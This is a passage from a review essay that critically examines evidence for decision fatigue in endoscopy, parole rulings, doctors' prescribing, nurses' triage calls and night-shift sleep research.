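Alert software can only mark polyps that the camera shows. If endoscopists examine the folds of the bowel less carefully as they tire, more polyps stay out of view. That would explain why alerts alone did not prevent the decline in Wuhan, while warnings about speed and blind spots apparently did. The share of withdrawals under six minutes was 19% both early and late across all the aided procedures there, but rose by ten percentage points without an aid.

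This explanation works less well for Montreal, because a poorer search should have reduced detection without the software too. Alert fatigue fits better. Late in the day, endoscopists with the software performed about as well as those without it, as would be expected if they were ignoring the alerts. But Huang and colleagues did not report whether endoscopists responded to fewer alerts. They also cite the extra detection gained per additional minute of withdrawal as support, but that gain barely changed with the software, from 10.5% early to 10.1% late, and fell from 21.6% to 15.3% without it.

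Chance could also account for much of the Montreal pattern. Detection fell by 10 points with alerts and rose by 1.5 without them, a difference of 11.5 points. Based on the published confidence intervals, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −1 to 24 points. The unassisted results alone are compatible with a fall of about 8 points. The abstract doesn't describe random assignment, so the patients with and without alerts may also have differed. The Danish results are evidence against either alert fatigue or a poorer search being a general effect, but only 139 patients there had an afternoon procedure with the software, so the study could have missed a moderate decline.

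Recordings of the procedures could separate the two explanations if a hospital randomly assigned patients both to a place in the list and to one of the aids, and logged every alert and what the endoscopist did next. Under alert fatigue, the software would mark as many real polyps late in the day as early, but endoscopists would examine fewer of them. If the search gets worse, the software would mark fewer real polyps late in the day because fewer would come into view. Reducing false alerts might help an endoscopist who has begun to ignore alerts, but one who is withdrawing the camera too fast needs to slow down.

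## Court records and the parole-judge study

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. The result became known as the "hungry judge" effect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who edited the paper for its journal, retold it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes commentators citing it to argue for AI in the courts, on the grounds that hunger doesn't affect software.

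### The original study

The study covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most rulings were on parole, and the rest were on matters such as removing a tracking device. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat, which divided the day into three sessions. Approvals fell during each session and returned to about 65% after each break, and all eight judges granted more requests at the start of a session than at the end.

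Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions depletes a judge's mental resources, so that a tired judge takes the simpler option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusing did seem to be less work, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and the written rulings averaged 47 words for refusals and 90 for approvals. But the researchers had no measure of the judges' mental resources or mood. Every break included food, so they couldn't separate the effect of eating from that of resting.

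The study's "refusals" included postponements, typically for about a month. Postponements made up 48% of refusals and about 31% of all rulings, compared with 36% for approvals. Some of the apparent harshness before lunch may therefore have been judges putting off decisions.

Second, the famous graph shows the first 95% of cases in each session, and its lowest points come from the few sessions that ran long. Danziger and colleagues note in the paper's supplement that a graph of the first 80% would show a fall of about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

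### Lawyers and the order of cases

The fatigue explanation works only if prisoners heard early and late in a session were alike. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because judges chose when to stop without knowing the details of the next case, and the order of cases depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Prisoners heard before and after a break had similar numbers of previous convictions and had served similar time. Those heard early had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have made approval less likely.

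Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in the same journal later that year, after interviewing people involved in the hearings. According to Chatziathanasiou, they learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners were also less likely to get parole. A lawyer with several clients could choose the order of their cases, and might have started with the strongest.

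Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer, and that few lawyers had several clients. However, Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not report how large the remaining decline was. Danziger and colleagues also denied that the order of cases depended on the prison, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

Lawyers probably explain little of the decline. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two of the original study's three authors, uses a newer set of rulings from the same parole system. Prisoners in the first three cases of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those heard later, and having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of only about three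 points' difference in the chance of parole between early and late cases.

The imbalance is still a problem because it shows that the order wasn't fully random. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service randomized the order, which also conflicts with the original account that the order depended on when lawyers arrived. If prisoners with lawyers tended to come first, early and late prisoners may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded.

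### Stopping before a long case

A judge who never tires could also produce a falling approval rate. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) imagined a judge who has an hour before a break and won't start a case that would run over. Approvals take longer than refusals, so the cases that still fit near the end of the hour are mostly refusals. A case that doesn't fit is heard first after the break, which raises the approval rate then, even though the judge would have made the same ruling before the break.

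The table shows how this works for 1,000 possible next cases, of which 360 deserve approval and 640 refusal, the same proportions as in the original data. It uses Glöckner's assumptions that approvals take 7.37 minutes on average and refusals 5.21, and that the times follow bell curves with a standard deviation of two minutes.

| Minutes left before the break | Approvals that would fit | Refusals that would fit | Approvals as a share of cases that fit |
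|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| 10 | 326 | 635 | 34% |
| 7 | 154 | 521 | 23% |
| 5 | 42 | 293 | 13% |
| 3 | 5 | 86 | 6% |

Suppose a judge starts only cases that will fit in the time left in the session. With 15 minutes left, any case fits, and 36% of the next cases will be approvals. With five minutes left, only about 12% of the approvals would fit, compared with 46% of the refusals, so the approval rate drops to 13%. When Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, the approval rate started at about 45% and fell steeply towards the end of the session.

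This explanation assumes that judges can guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about it. Glöckner replies that a rough guess would be enough, from something like the amount of paperwork or whether the prisoner had a lawyer. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops after the first case that runs over the limit. The decline disappeared in this simulation, but a fall of about 15 points returned when he dropped the last 5% of cases, as the original graph did, and made consecutive rulings slightly similar. The case that runs over is more likely to be long, and long cases are more likely to be approvals, so dropping cases at the end of sessions removes too many approvals.

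Glöckner estimates that these mechanisms could explain 15 to 45 points of the 65-point drop. They don't explain why approvals were so common at the start of the day, because judges were unlikely to carry cases over from the previous afternoon.

One of the original findings fits both explanations. When Danziger and colleagues analyzed the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases predicted refusals. They took this as a hint that making decisions tires judges more than the passing of time does. But a judge who has heard many cases in a given time must have had short cases, which are mostly refusals. If rulings made close together tend to be similar, the next ruling is more likely to be a refusal even if the judge isn't tired.

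### Is the effect too large?

Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large. He relies on Glöckner's calculation that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 2. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations, and differs from the d′ of signal detection theory. A d of 2 is about the size of the height difference between Dutch men and women. In a large review of social psychology, the few effects near this size were almost true by definition, such as the finding that psychological ratings are reliable. If hunger affected people this much, Lakens writes, everyone would already know, and society would avoid scheduling surgery or lessons just before lunch.

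The size of the drop is a good reason to doubt that fatigue caused all of it, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. By the same conversion, the 45-point fall in the first 80% of cases gives a d of about 1.1. The newer parole records show a fall from about 60% to 30%, or a d of about 0.7, which is still large for a psychological effect but not absurdly large.

### Ego depletion and its replications

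The depletion account drew on a theory called *ego depletion*, which holds that self-control and deliberate choice use up a single limited mental resource. Experiments on it usually have two parts. In a 1998 study by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, people who first had to resist eating chocolates then gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle. Other researchers extended the idea to choices and found, for example, that German car buyers accepted more of the manufacturer's default options later in a long series of decisions, especially after choosing among many alternatives. Some experiments suggested that rest, a good mood or sugar could restore the resource, so a meal break seemed a plausible remedy.

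A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests found an average effect of about d = 0.6. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and a later analysis that corrected for this reduced the estimate to about 0.2, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Two large replication projects then found almost no effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people with the same procedure and found an effect size (d) of 0.04. Baumeister objected that the task differed from those in his original experiments. The second project, led by Baumeister's longtime collaborator Kathleen Vohs, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a d of 0.06.

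These replications leave much less reason to expect a large effect in the parole data. They don't rule out fatigue in judges, because they tested whether a short effort on one task makes people worse at a different one, and the judges did the same work for an hour or more at a time.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) traces the concept of decision fatigue to ego depletion. Newer accounts based on motivation have some experimental support. In a 2020 study of 686 people, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues found that demanding effort made people settle for less evidence before answering in a later task. A judge might decide more hastily after similar effort, but the result doesn't predict whether haste would lead to more parole refusals.

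### The newer parole records

Meier and colleagues analysed 804 parole rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The chance of parole fell by about 1.4 percentage points with each later position in a session. They kept the cases at the end of each session, which may partly explain why the decline was smaller than in the original graph. They left out postponements, which also became more common later in a session.

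The decline persisted in several tests of the earlier objections. It changed little when Meier and colleagues reweighted the data so that lawyers were about equally common early and late in a session, and it was similar when they compared only cases heard by the same judge in the same session. This second comparison matters because sessions with many cases tend to have many quick refusals, which could produce a decline in the pooled data even if approval rates stayed steady within each session.

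Meier and colleagues' other tests of Glöckner's explanation are less convincing. If judges left long cases until after a break, cases should get shorter as a session goes on. They found no such trend, but their 95% confidence interval is compatible with cases becoming almost three minutes shorter over ten positions. The decline shrank but remained when they dropped the last three cases of each session. However, Glöckner had shown that dropping cases at the end of sessions can itself create a decline.

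Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners heard later were more likely to return to prison after their release. They interpret this as evidence that early release prevents reoffending. On their main estimate, parole lowers a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, although only 42% of all prisoners in the sample returned. The interval around that estimate is wide, but such a large benefit from leaving prison a few months early is surprising. It would be easier to explain if the prisoners heard later were already more likely to reoffend and judges noticed signs of this that the researchers could not measure. Meier and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the differences they measured.

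The original data still support the conclusion that these judges approved fewer requests late in a session than early in one. They don't show how much of the decline came from the judges rather than from the order of cases or the timing of breaks. Other researchers can't easily check, because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues the data did not allow them to share it. A parole board could separate these causes by randomizing the order of cases and fixing break times in advance. Reversing the order of batches served a similar purpose in English breast screening.

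Even if fatigue were proven to affect the rulings, that wouldn't mean the late ones were worse. The judges might have been too strict before lunch or too lenient after it, and approval rates alone can't show which.

### Other courts

Later studies of courts have found smaller effects or different patterns. Choudhury and Saravanan describe an analysis of 39,157 arraignments, the hearings at which defendants first answer the charges, which found that the time of a hearing had small and inconsistent effects on release and bail decisions. The sample was about 35 times as large as that of the original parole study. A second study followed two judges through 284 bail cases. The order of cases and the length of the session affected the amount of bail both judges set, and one judge became less engaged. This is some evidence for decision fatigue, but two judges are too few to show what judges generally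 do.

In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023), Plonsky, Chen and colleagues studied asylum judges who were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants than to later ones. They proposed that the cause was a wish to be consistent, or to appear so. According to Meier and colleagues, these judges decided at most five cases a day. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation with so few cases, and it should have pushed the judges towards refusal if refusal was the default.

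Plonsky and colleagues suggest that judges may increasingly favour whichever side is more likely to challenge a ruling, because a challenge could expose inconsistencies. For example, a rejected applicant might cite a similar applicant whom the same judge approved earlier. Each approval gives later applicants another case to cite, so refusing them becomes riskier for the judge.

The same motive could make parole judges stricter if they worried more about objections from the prosecution. So, like decision fatigue, it can explain a trend in either direction. But it doesn't readily explain why approvals would recover after a meal, since a judge's earlier rulings are still on record.

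## Doctors' and nurses' decisions across the working day

Most research on decision fatigue concerns healthcare, which accounts for 13 of the 23 studies in the review by Choudhury and Saravanan. Only two concern judges. The usual method resembles that of the parole study. Researchers take a large set of records, compare how often doctors make a particular choice early and late in the day, and ask whether tiredness could explain the difference.

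### Changes that look like decision fatigue

One of the first medical findings came from Jeffrey Linder and colleagues, who analysed antibiotic prescribing in 21,867 primary care visits by adults with coughs, colds and similar infections. According to HealthDay (2014), prescribing rose during both the morning and the afternoon, and about 5% more patients received antibiotics at the end of a session than at the start. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* reports that doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe in the fourth hour than in the first. The two figures agree if the 26% refers to odds, because doctors prescribed antibiotics for 44% of patients overall, and at about that rate a 26% rise in odds means five or six more patients in every 100.

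Late in a session, doctors also prescribed more antibiotics to patients who probably needed them. That doesn't fit easily with the usual explanation, which is that prescribing is easier than explaining a refusal to a disappointed patient. Patient Care Online's *Antibiotic Prescriptions for ARIs More Likely at Day’s End* describes an earlier version of the analysis. For illnesses that don't normally call for antibiotics, the prescribing rate was 50.6% in the last hour of a session, compared with 47.6% before then. For illnesses that often do, such as pneumonia, it was 78.8% compared with 76.4%.

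The easy option with cancer screening is to leave it for another visit. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, studied 33 American practices. Clinicians ordered breast screening for 63.7% of eligible women seen at 8 a.m., 48.7% at 11 a.m., 56.2% at noon and about 48% from 4 p.m. onward. Orders for bowel cancer screening fell from 36.5% at 8 a.m. to 23.4% at 5 p.m. Many of the missing orders were not made up later. Within a year, 33.2% of the women seen at 8 a.m. had completed breast screening, compared with 17.8% of those seen at 5 p.m.

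The recovery at noon, which could suggest that a lunch break helps, mostly disappears when Hsiang and colleagues compare each clinician's appointments only with one another and adjust for differences between patients. Relative to 8 a.m., the adjusted odds ratios for a breast screening order were 0.55 at 11 a.m., 0.60 at noon, 0.68 at 3 p.m. and 0.49 at 4 p.m. For bowel screening, the odds were lower at noon than at 11 a.m. Orders held steady between 1 p.m. and 3 p.m., when steadily growing fatigue should have reduced them. Hsiang and colleagues note that a sudden drop late in the afternoon could also come from clinicians running late or patients wanting to go home.

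*The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making* (Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest effect, among eight surgeons at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic. The surgeons scheduled an operation for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7% of those they saw near the end (Linköping University, 2019). The paper's abstract gives a difference of 33 percentage points, presumably because it groups early and late appointments differently. Scheduling surgery takes more work than not scheduling it, because the surgeon has to file a separate record and sometimes arrange a blood test or heart trace.

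Gustav Tinghög, one of the researchers, said in the interview *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries* (2019) that patients got their time slots essentially by chance. If so, the surgeon study is stronger evidence than the antibiotic and screening studies. But it covers only 848 appointments with eight surgeons, and the standard methods for calculating uncertainty become unreliable with so few people.

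How researchers divide up the day can affect whether they find more opioid prescribing later in the day. Philpot, Khokhar and colleagues (2018), in *Time of Day is Associated with Opioid Prescribing for Low Back Pain*, examined 2,772 visits for back pain at the Mayo Clinic, about a fifth of which ended with an opioid prescription. They made three comparisons, adjusting each for differences between patients and doctors. The odds of a prescription were 1.14 times as high in the afternoon as in the morning, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.45). They were 1.41 times as high after 2 p.m. as before 11 a.m., and 1.60 times as high in the fourth hour of a session as in the first.

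*Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* (Neprash and Barnett, 2019) covered 678,319 appointments for new pain problems with 5,603 American doctors. The doctors prescribed opioids at 4.0% of the first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of the 19th to 21st. Prescriptions of anti-inflammatory painkillers and referrals to physiotherapy barely changed over the day.

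### Predictions that failed

A fairer test of the theory is to state in advance which decisions should become more common and which less. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, did this for 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian general practitioners (GPs). They reasoned that it is easier to prescribe drugs that patients want for their symptoms, such as antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives). They also reasoned that it is easier to skip preventive drugs, such as statins for cholesterol or medicines for weak bones, because the GP has to remember them and persuade the patient to take them.

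In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) studied about 2 million consultations with 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. They included antibiotics for colds and spinal X-rays for back pain because earlier research had suggested that decision fatigue affects these choices.

In *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (2025), Kruer, Boyd and colleagues asked whether fatigue builds up over consecutive working days. They followed 43 doctors at two American hospitals and counted five kinds of event that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing a laxative together with a drug for diarrhoea. Because hospitals have no agreed measure of decision fatigue, a group of doctors, pharmacists and other staff chose the events by brainstorming.

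The table compares the predictions with the results. The Australian figures are changes in odds for every 15 further patients.

| Study | Decision | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | Antibiotics | Rise | Rise of 8.7% |
| Maier and colleagues | Opioids | Rise | None detected |
| Maier and colleagues | Benzodiazepines | Rise | Fall of 6.3% |
| Maier and colleagues | Statins | Fall | Fall of 21% |
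| Maier and colleagues | Osteoporosis drugs | Fall | Fall of 25% |
| Gutman and colleagues | Antibiotics for colds | Rise | 9.7% at 08:00, 8.8% at 16:00 |
| Gutman and colleagues | Spinal X-rays for back pain | Rise | 1.6% at 08:00, 1.4% at 16:00 |
| Kruer and colleagues | Possible poor decisions | Rise over consecutive days | None detected |

Three of the five Australian predictions were correct, and those three results recurred in a second sample from 2000 to 2003. But the rise in antibiotic prescribing is small, at roughly one more prescription per 100 patients by the end of an average day of about 15 patients. The raw figures show a larger rise, from 10% of first consultations to 16.6% of fortieth ones, whereas the adjusted trend would raise 10% only to about 12%. The difference may arise because GPs who see 40 patients in a day prescribe more antibiotics at every hour.

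In the army clinics, other decisions did change. Doctors granted sick leave at 12.4% of consultations at 08:00 and 8.0% at 16:00, while referrals to emergency departments rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. Gutman and colleagues suggest that tired doctors chose what took less effort and suited the army. However, by the same reasoning that explains extra antibiotics, granting the sick leave a soldier wants could also be the easy option, so a rise in sick leave would have fitted decision fatigue just as well. Sick leave could also have fallen because soldiers who feel too ill to work have good reason to see a doctor first thing in the morning.

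Opposite trends can even occur with the same drug in the same hospital. Agarwal, Joseph and Sanchez, in *Time on shift in the emergency department and decision to prescribe opioids*, studied emergency doctors in Boston. For fractures and kidney stones, which sometimes justify opioids, prescribing rose from 28% in the first hour of a shift to 40% in the last. For headache, back pain and fibromyalgia, which usually don't, it fell from 40% to 23%. The doctors' prescribing therefore followed the guidelines more closely late in the shift than at the start. If opioids were the easy option for a tired doctor, both rates should have risen.

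The hospital doctors didn't make poor decisions detectably more often as they worked more days in a row, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Its confidence interval for a seven-day block includes both a one-quarter fall and a two-thirds rise in the odds of an event. The doctors also went home each evening, so the result provides little evidence about fatigue within a day.

Kruer and colleagues did find more events on busy days, with the odds rising by 10.7% for each additional patient. They interpret this as a sign that heavy workloads threaten the quality of care. But a doctor with more patients has more chances for at least one event, just as a radiologist has more chances for an error on a busy shift. Events occurred on 22.8% of days, and the median doctor saw 13 patients. If the risk per patient never changed, a fourteenth patient would raise the odds of an event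 by about 9%, nearly all of the observed increase.

### Different patients at different hours

In all of these studies, except perhaps the surgeons', doctors may have seen different kinds of patients at different times. In Neprash and Barnett's data, 42.6% of patients in the first six appointments of the day had at least two chronic conditions, compared with 35.3% in the 13th to 21st. Neprash and Barnett adjusted for this and other differences, but their records didn't include how much pain each patient was in.

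The Australian results are especially open to this objection. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for the visit. If GPs do more routine check-ups in the morning and see more people with sudden infections later, they will prescribe fewer statins and more antibiotics as the day goes on, even if they never tire.

In Swedish primary care records, antibiotic prescribing was higher outside normal hours mostly because patients came with different illnesses. *Diagnosis-linked antibiotic prescribing in Swedish primary care* reports that doctors prescribed antibiotics at 42% of visits for respiratory infections during normal hours and 55% outside them. The rates for each illness were similar: 85% and 91% for ear infections, 80% and 84% for sore throats, and 10% and 9% for ordinary colds. But ear infections and sore throats made up about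 24% of these visits during normal hours and 42% outside them. Applying the normal-hours rate for each illness to the out-of-hours patients gives about 52%, so the mix of illnesses accounts for roughly 10 of the 13 percentage points.

Linder's team looked only at respiratory infections, and prescribing rose both for illnesses that often need antibiotics and for those that don't. That makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to a changing mix of patients. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis doesn't fully solve this problem, because a doctor who has decided to prescribe an antibiotic may be more likely to record a bad cold as sinusitis. The army study looked at one diagnosis, upper respiratory infection, and found no consistent rise.

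Time pressure is another explanation, because doctors tend to fall further behind as the day goes on. Neprash and Barnett compared appointments at the same hour of the day and found that doctors prescribed opioids at 4.4% of those starting less than ten minutes late and 5.2% of those starting at least an hour late. The news service CIDRAP describes another American study in which shorter visits more often ended with an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. A doctor who is behind schedule may take shortcuts without being tired. Extra breaks could help if tiredness is the cause, but they would put late doctors further behind.

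### A Swedish test with similar callers

Andersson and colleagues designed their study of Swedish advice-line nurses to avoid these problems. Two of the researchers, Persson and Tinghög, had also worked on the surgeon study. The new study was a *registered report*, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They first explored 203,100 older judgments to find fair comparisons. They then fixed their hypotheses, exclusion rules and standard of evidence before analysing 231,076 new calls handled by 174 nurses.

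Their first comparison used the weekday overlap between morning and afternoon shifts, when callers reached tired or fresh nurses almost at random. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The same pool of nurses worked both shifts, so any difference between the shifts was unlikely to come from differences between the nurses themselves.

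The second comparison covered busy periods around a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only periods in which a nurse took at least five calls before the break and at least five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls. These calls were close together, so the mix of callers had little time to change.

The predictions came from *rational inattention*, a theory from economics about people for whom information is useful but costly to obtain. A nurse stops questioning a caller when another question no longer seems worth the effort. In the theory, the chance that she gives a caller rating *i* is:

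P(i) = pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

Here pᵢ is how often the nurse gives rating i overall, vᵢ is how good that rating would be for this caller, and λ is the cost of information. Andersson and colleagues represent fatigue as a rise in λ. As λ increases, her rating depends less on the caller's condition and more on her usual ratings.

For example, suppose a nurse uses only two ratings, "wait" for 70% of callers and "urgent" for 30%. The right rating is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With λ at 0.25, she rates urgent callers correctly 96% of the time. If fatigue doubles λ to 0.5 and her usual rates stay fixed, that falls to 76%. For callers who can safely wait, it falls only from 99% to 95%, so most of her mistakes are rating urgent callers "wait".

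This implies the first prediction, that tired nurses would fall back on their usual rating. Andersson and colleagues tested it with each nurse's personal default, the rating she most often gave for the same type of call, such as chest pain. The formula alone doesn't imply the second prediction, that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings. In the example, fatigue makes the nurse say "wait" more often, so the two predictions can conflict when a nurse's usual rating is low.

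### Results of the Swedish study

Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. The relative increase from morning to midnight was 43%, compared with 33% in Neprash and Barnett's opioid study. This is consistent with the second prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the mix of callers also changes over the day. Many of those who phone at midnight can't go to their local clinic until morning.

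Andersson and colleagues found little difference between tired and fresh nurses taking similar calls. The table gives their four main results. A Bayes factor of 22 means the data are 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has an effect in the predicted direction.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference when more tired (95% credible interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
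| Late in shift vs just started | Odds of choosing personal default | 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Late in shift vs just started | Urgency rating | 0.05 standard deviations higher (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before vs after a break | Odds of choosing personal default | 0.91 times as high (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before vs after a break | Urgency rating | 0.04 standard deviations lower (−0.02 to 0.10) | 48 |

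The differences around breaks were the opposite of those predicted. This conflicts with an earlier study of 150 helpline nurses, also in Choudhury and Saravanan's review, which found that nurses made more cautious decisions the longer it had been since their last break.

The Bayes factors make the evidence for no effect look stronger than it is. Their size depends on which effects the researchers consider possible if fatigue does matter. The plan for the main models assumed a bell curve of possible effects with a standard deviation of 10, although urgency ratings only ran from 0 to 4. Most of those effects were impossibly large, so a small observed difference counts heavily against the hypothesis that fatigue matters. Andersson and colleagues had assumed a much narrower range when planning the sample size, and under that assumption the urgency result from the overlapping shifts would favour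 no effect by only about 3 to 1.

The credible intervals are a better guide because they depend much less on that choice. The largest plausible increase in urgency late in a shift is about 0.10 standard deviations, equivalent to a tired nurse rating one call in seven one level higher than a fresh nurse would. Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect twice that size, which was still only half the effect in the surgeon study. The Swedish data are therefore strong evidence against a large shift in urgency ratings over a normal working day, but a small one remains possible.

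### Limits of the Swedish study

The nurses worked in good conditions for avoiding fatigue. Most shifts lasted six to eight hours, with a half-hour lunch and one or two 15-minute breaks. Nurses typically handled about 21 calls per shift and averaged almost five minutes between calls, including time spent writing up the case. A nurse near the end of her shift had worked a long day, but she might have had a break recently. In the comparison around breaks, a typical run of five calls could last less than an hour. Neither comparison covers people who make decisions for four hours without stopping.

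All the nurses were specialists at one national service, and the data came from three of its 21 regional providers. The nurses used software that guided them through the caller's symptoms. This could keep a tired nurse from skipping questions, so fatigue might have a greater effect on people who work without such software. Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used the software.

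The researchers also did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. They inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so some of these gaps may have been spent on paperwork or training. If so, the nurses would have been less rested afterwards than the researchers assumed, which could hide a real effect.

The most important gap is that nobody checked whether the ratings were right. If tired nurses rated some callers too high and others too low, their average urgency rating could stay the same while their judgment got worse. Nurses whose ratings became more erratic should also choose their personal defaults less often. The estimate for calls before a break shows less use of defaults, but it is too uncertain to be evidence of a change. To find out whether tired nurses judge worse, researchers would need to link each call to the patient's later outcome and compare how often tired and fresh nurses missed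 a serious illness or sent someone to hospital unnecessarily.

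## Night work, sleep loss and the body clock

Some of the records described so far include night work. Radiologists found fewer fractures after a night shift, and Swedish advice-line nurses rated more callers as urgent around midnight, although the mix of callers had also changed by then. Someone judging cases at 04:00 may have worked for hours without a break. They have often also been awake for a long time, may have slept badly the day before, and are close to the low point of the body clock.

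### The two-process model

Sleep researchers explain alertness by two processes. Process S is a pressure to sleep that builds with hours awake and falls during sleep. Process C is a daily rhythm that follows the body clock, whether or not the person has slept. In *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (2022), Borbély traces the model to experiments on rats. Rats kept awake for 12 or 24 hours afterwards produced more of the slow brain waves typical of deep sleep, and the increase was larger after 24 hours. Animals whose body clock had been destroyed still slept more deeply after sleep loss, so Process S doesn't depend on Process C.

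The 1984 version of the model gives rates for Process S. On a scale from 0 to 1, where S₀ is the pressure at the start and t is time in hours:

Awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: S = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

A person who regularly sleeps for eight hours wakes with a pressure of about 0.09 and goes to bed with about 0.62.

Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reports that the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly at about 22:00 and most weakly at about 05:00 to 06:00. Early versions of the model assumed that the peak was in the afternoon. Dijk's evidence comes from *forced desynchrony* experiments, in which people live in a laboratory on "days" much longer or shorter than 24 hours. The body clock can't adjust to such a schedule, so people take tests at nearly every combination of body-clock time and hours awake.

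In one of these experiments, being awake for 25 hours had only a small effect on performance in a symbol-matching test at 22:00. At 06:00, people did fairly well if they had been awake for 5 to 10 hours, but very badly after 20 to 25. The low point of the body clock therefore impairs performance most in people who have been awake for a long time.

Night work also causes sleep loss. Someone who goes to bed in the morning falls asleep easily because sleep pressure is high, but the body clock then promotes waking, and sleep becomes broken after a few hours.

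### The fourth hour by day and by night

Suppose a nurse works from 08:00 to 20:00 on one day and from 20:00 to 08:00 on another, and wakes at 06:30 on both days after a normal night's sleep. The table applies the formulas above to her two shifts.

| Point in the shift | Clock time | Hours since last sleep | Sleep pressure | Body clock's push to stay awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift, after 4 hours | 12:00 | 5.5 | 0.33 | Rising |
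| Day shift, after 10 hours | 18:00 | 11.5 | 0.52 | Approaching its peak |
| Night shift, after 4 hours | 00:00 | 17.5 | 0.65 | Just past its peak |
| Night shift, after 4 hours, with sleep from 17:00 to 19:00 | 00:00 | 5 | 0.47 | Just past its peak |
| Night shift, after 10 hours | 06:00 | 23.5 | 0.75 | At its lowest |

Four hours into a shift, sleep pressure is about twice as high at midnight on the night shift as at noon on the day shift. A work log that records only hours since the start of the shift would not show this difference. Sleeping for two hours before the night shift removes more than half of it, and Dijk cites evidence that a nap improves performance on simulated night shifts.

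The worst part of this night comes later, because the push to stay awake falls from near its peak at midnight to its lowest point at 06:00, while sleep pressure rises only from 0.65 to 0.75. If the shift had started at 01:00, its fourth hour would have ended at 05:00, near that low point.

### The psychomotor vigilance task

The standard test of what sleep loss does to attention is the psychomotor vigilance task. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* describes the usual ten-minute version. People watch a screen and press a button as soon as a millisecond counter appears, at random intervals of one to nine seconds. Nothing has to be judged, so there is little to learn and no criterion for saying "yes". A response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse. (This isn't quite the same as a lapse in judgment work, where a person answers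 an item without attending to it.)

Short nights increase these lapses, and the increase can speed up over time. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared people restricted to 5 hours of sleep a night with people restricted to 6.5. Lapses increased at almost the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate rose to about 2.7 times its first-week level in the 5-hour group but stayed about the same in the 6.5-hour group.

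The two-process model doesn't capture this accumulation well. Dijk describes an experiment in which people had six hours in bed for seven nights. The slow brain waves that are supposed to track sleep pressure rose by just 6%, and such increases level off after a few nights, but people's performance kept getting worse. The sleep pressures in the table above are therefore more useful for a first night shift than for the fifth in a row.

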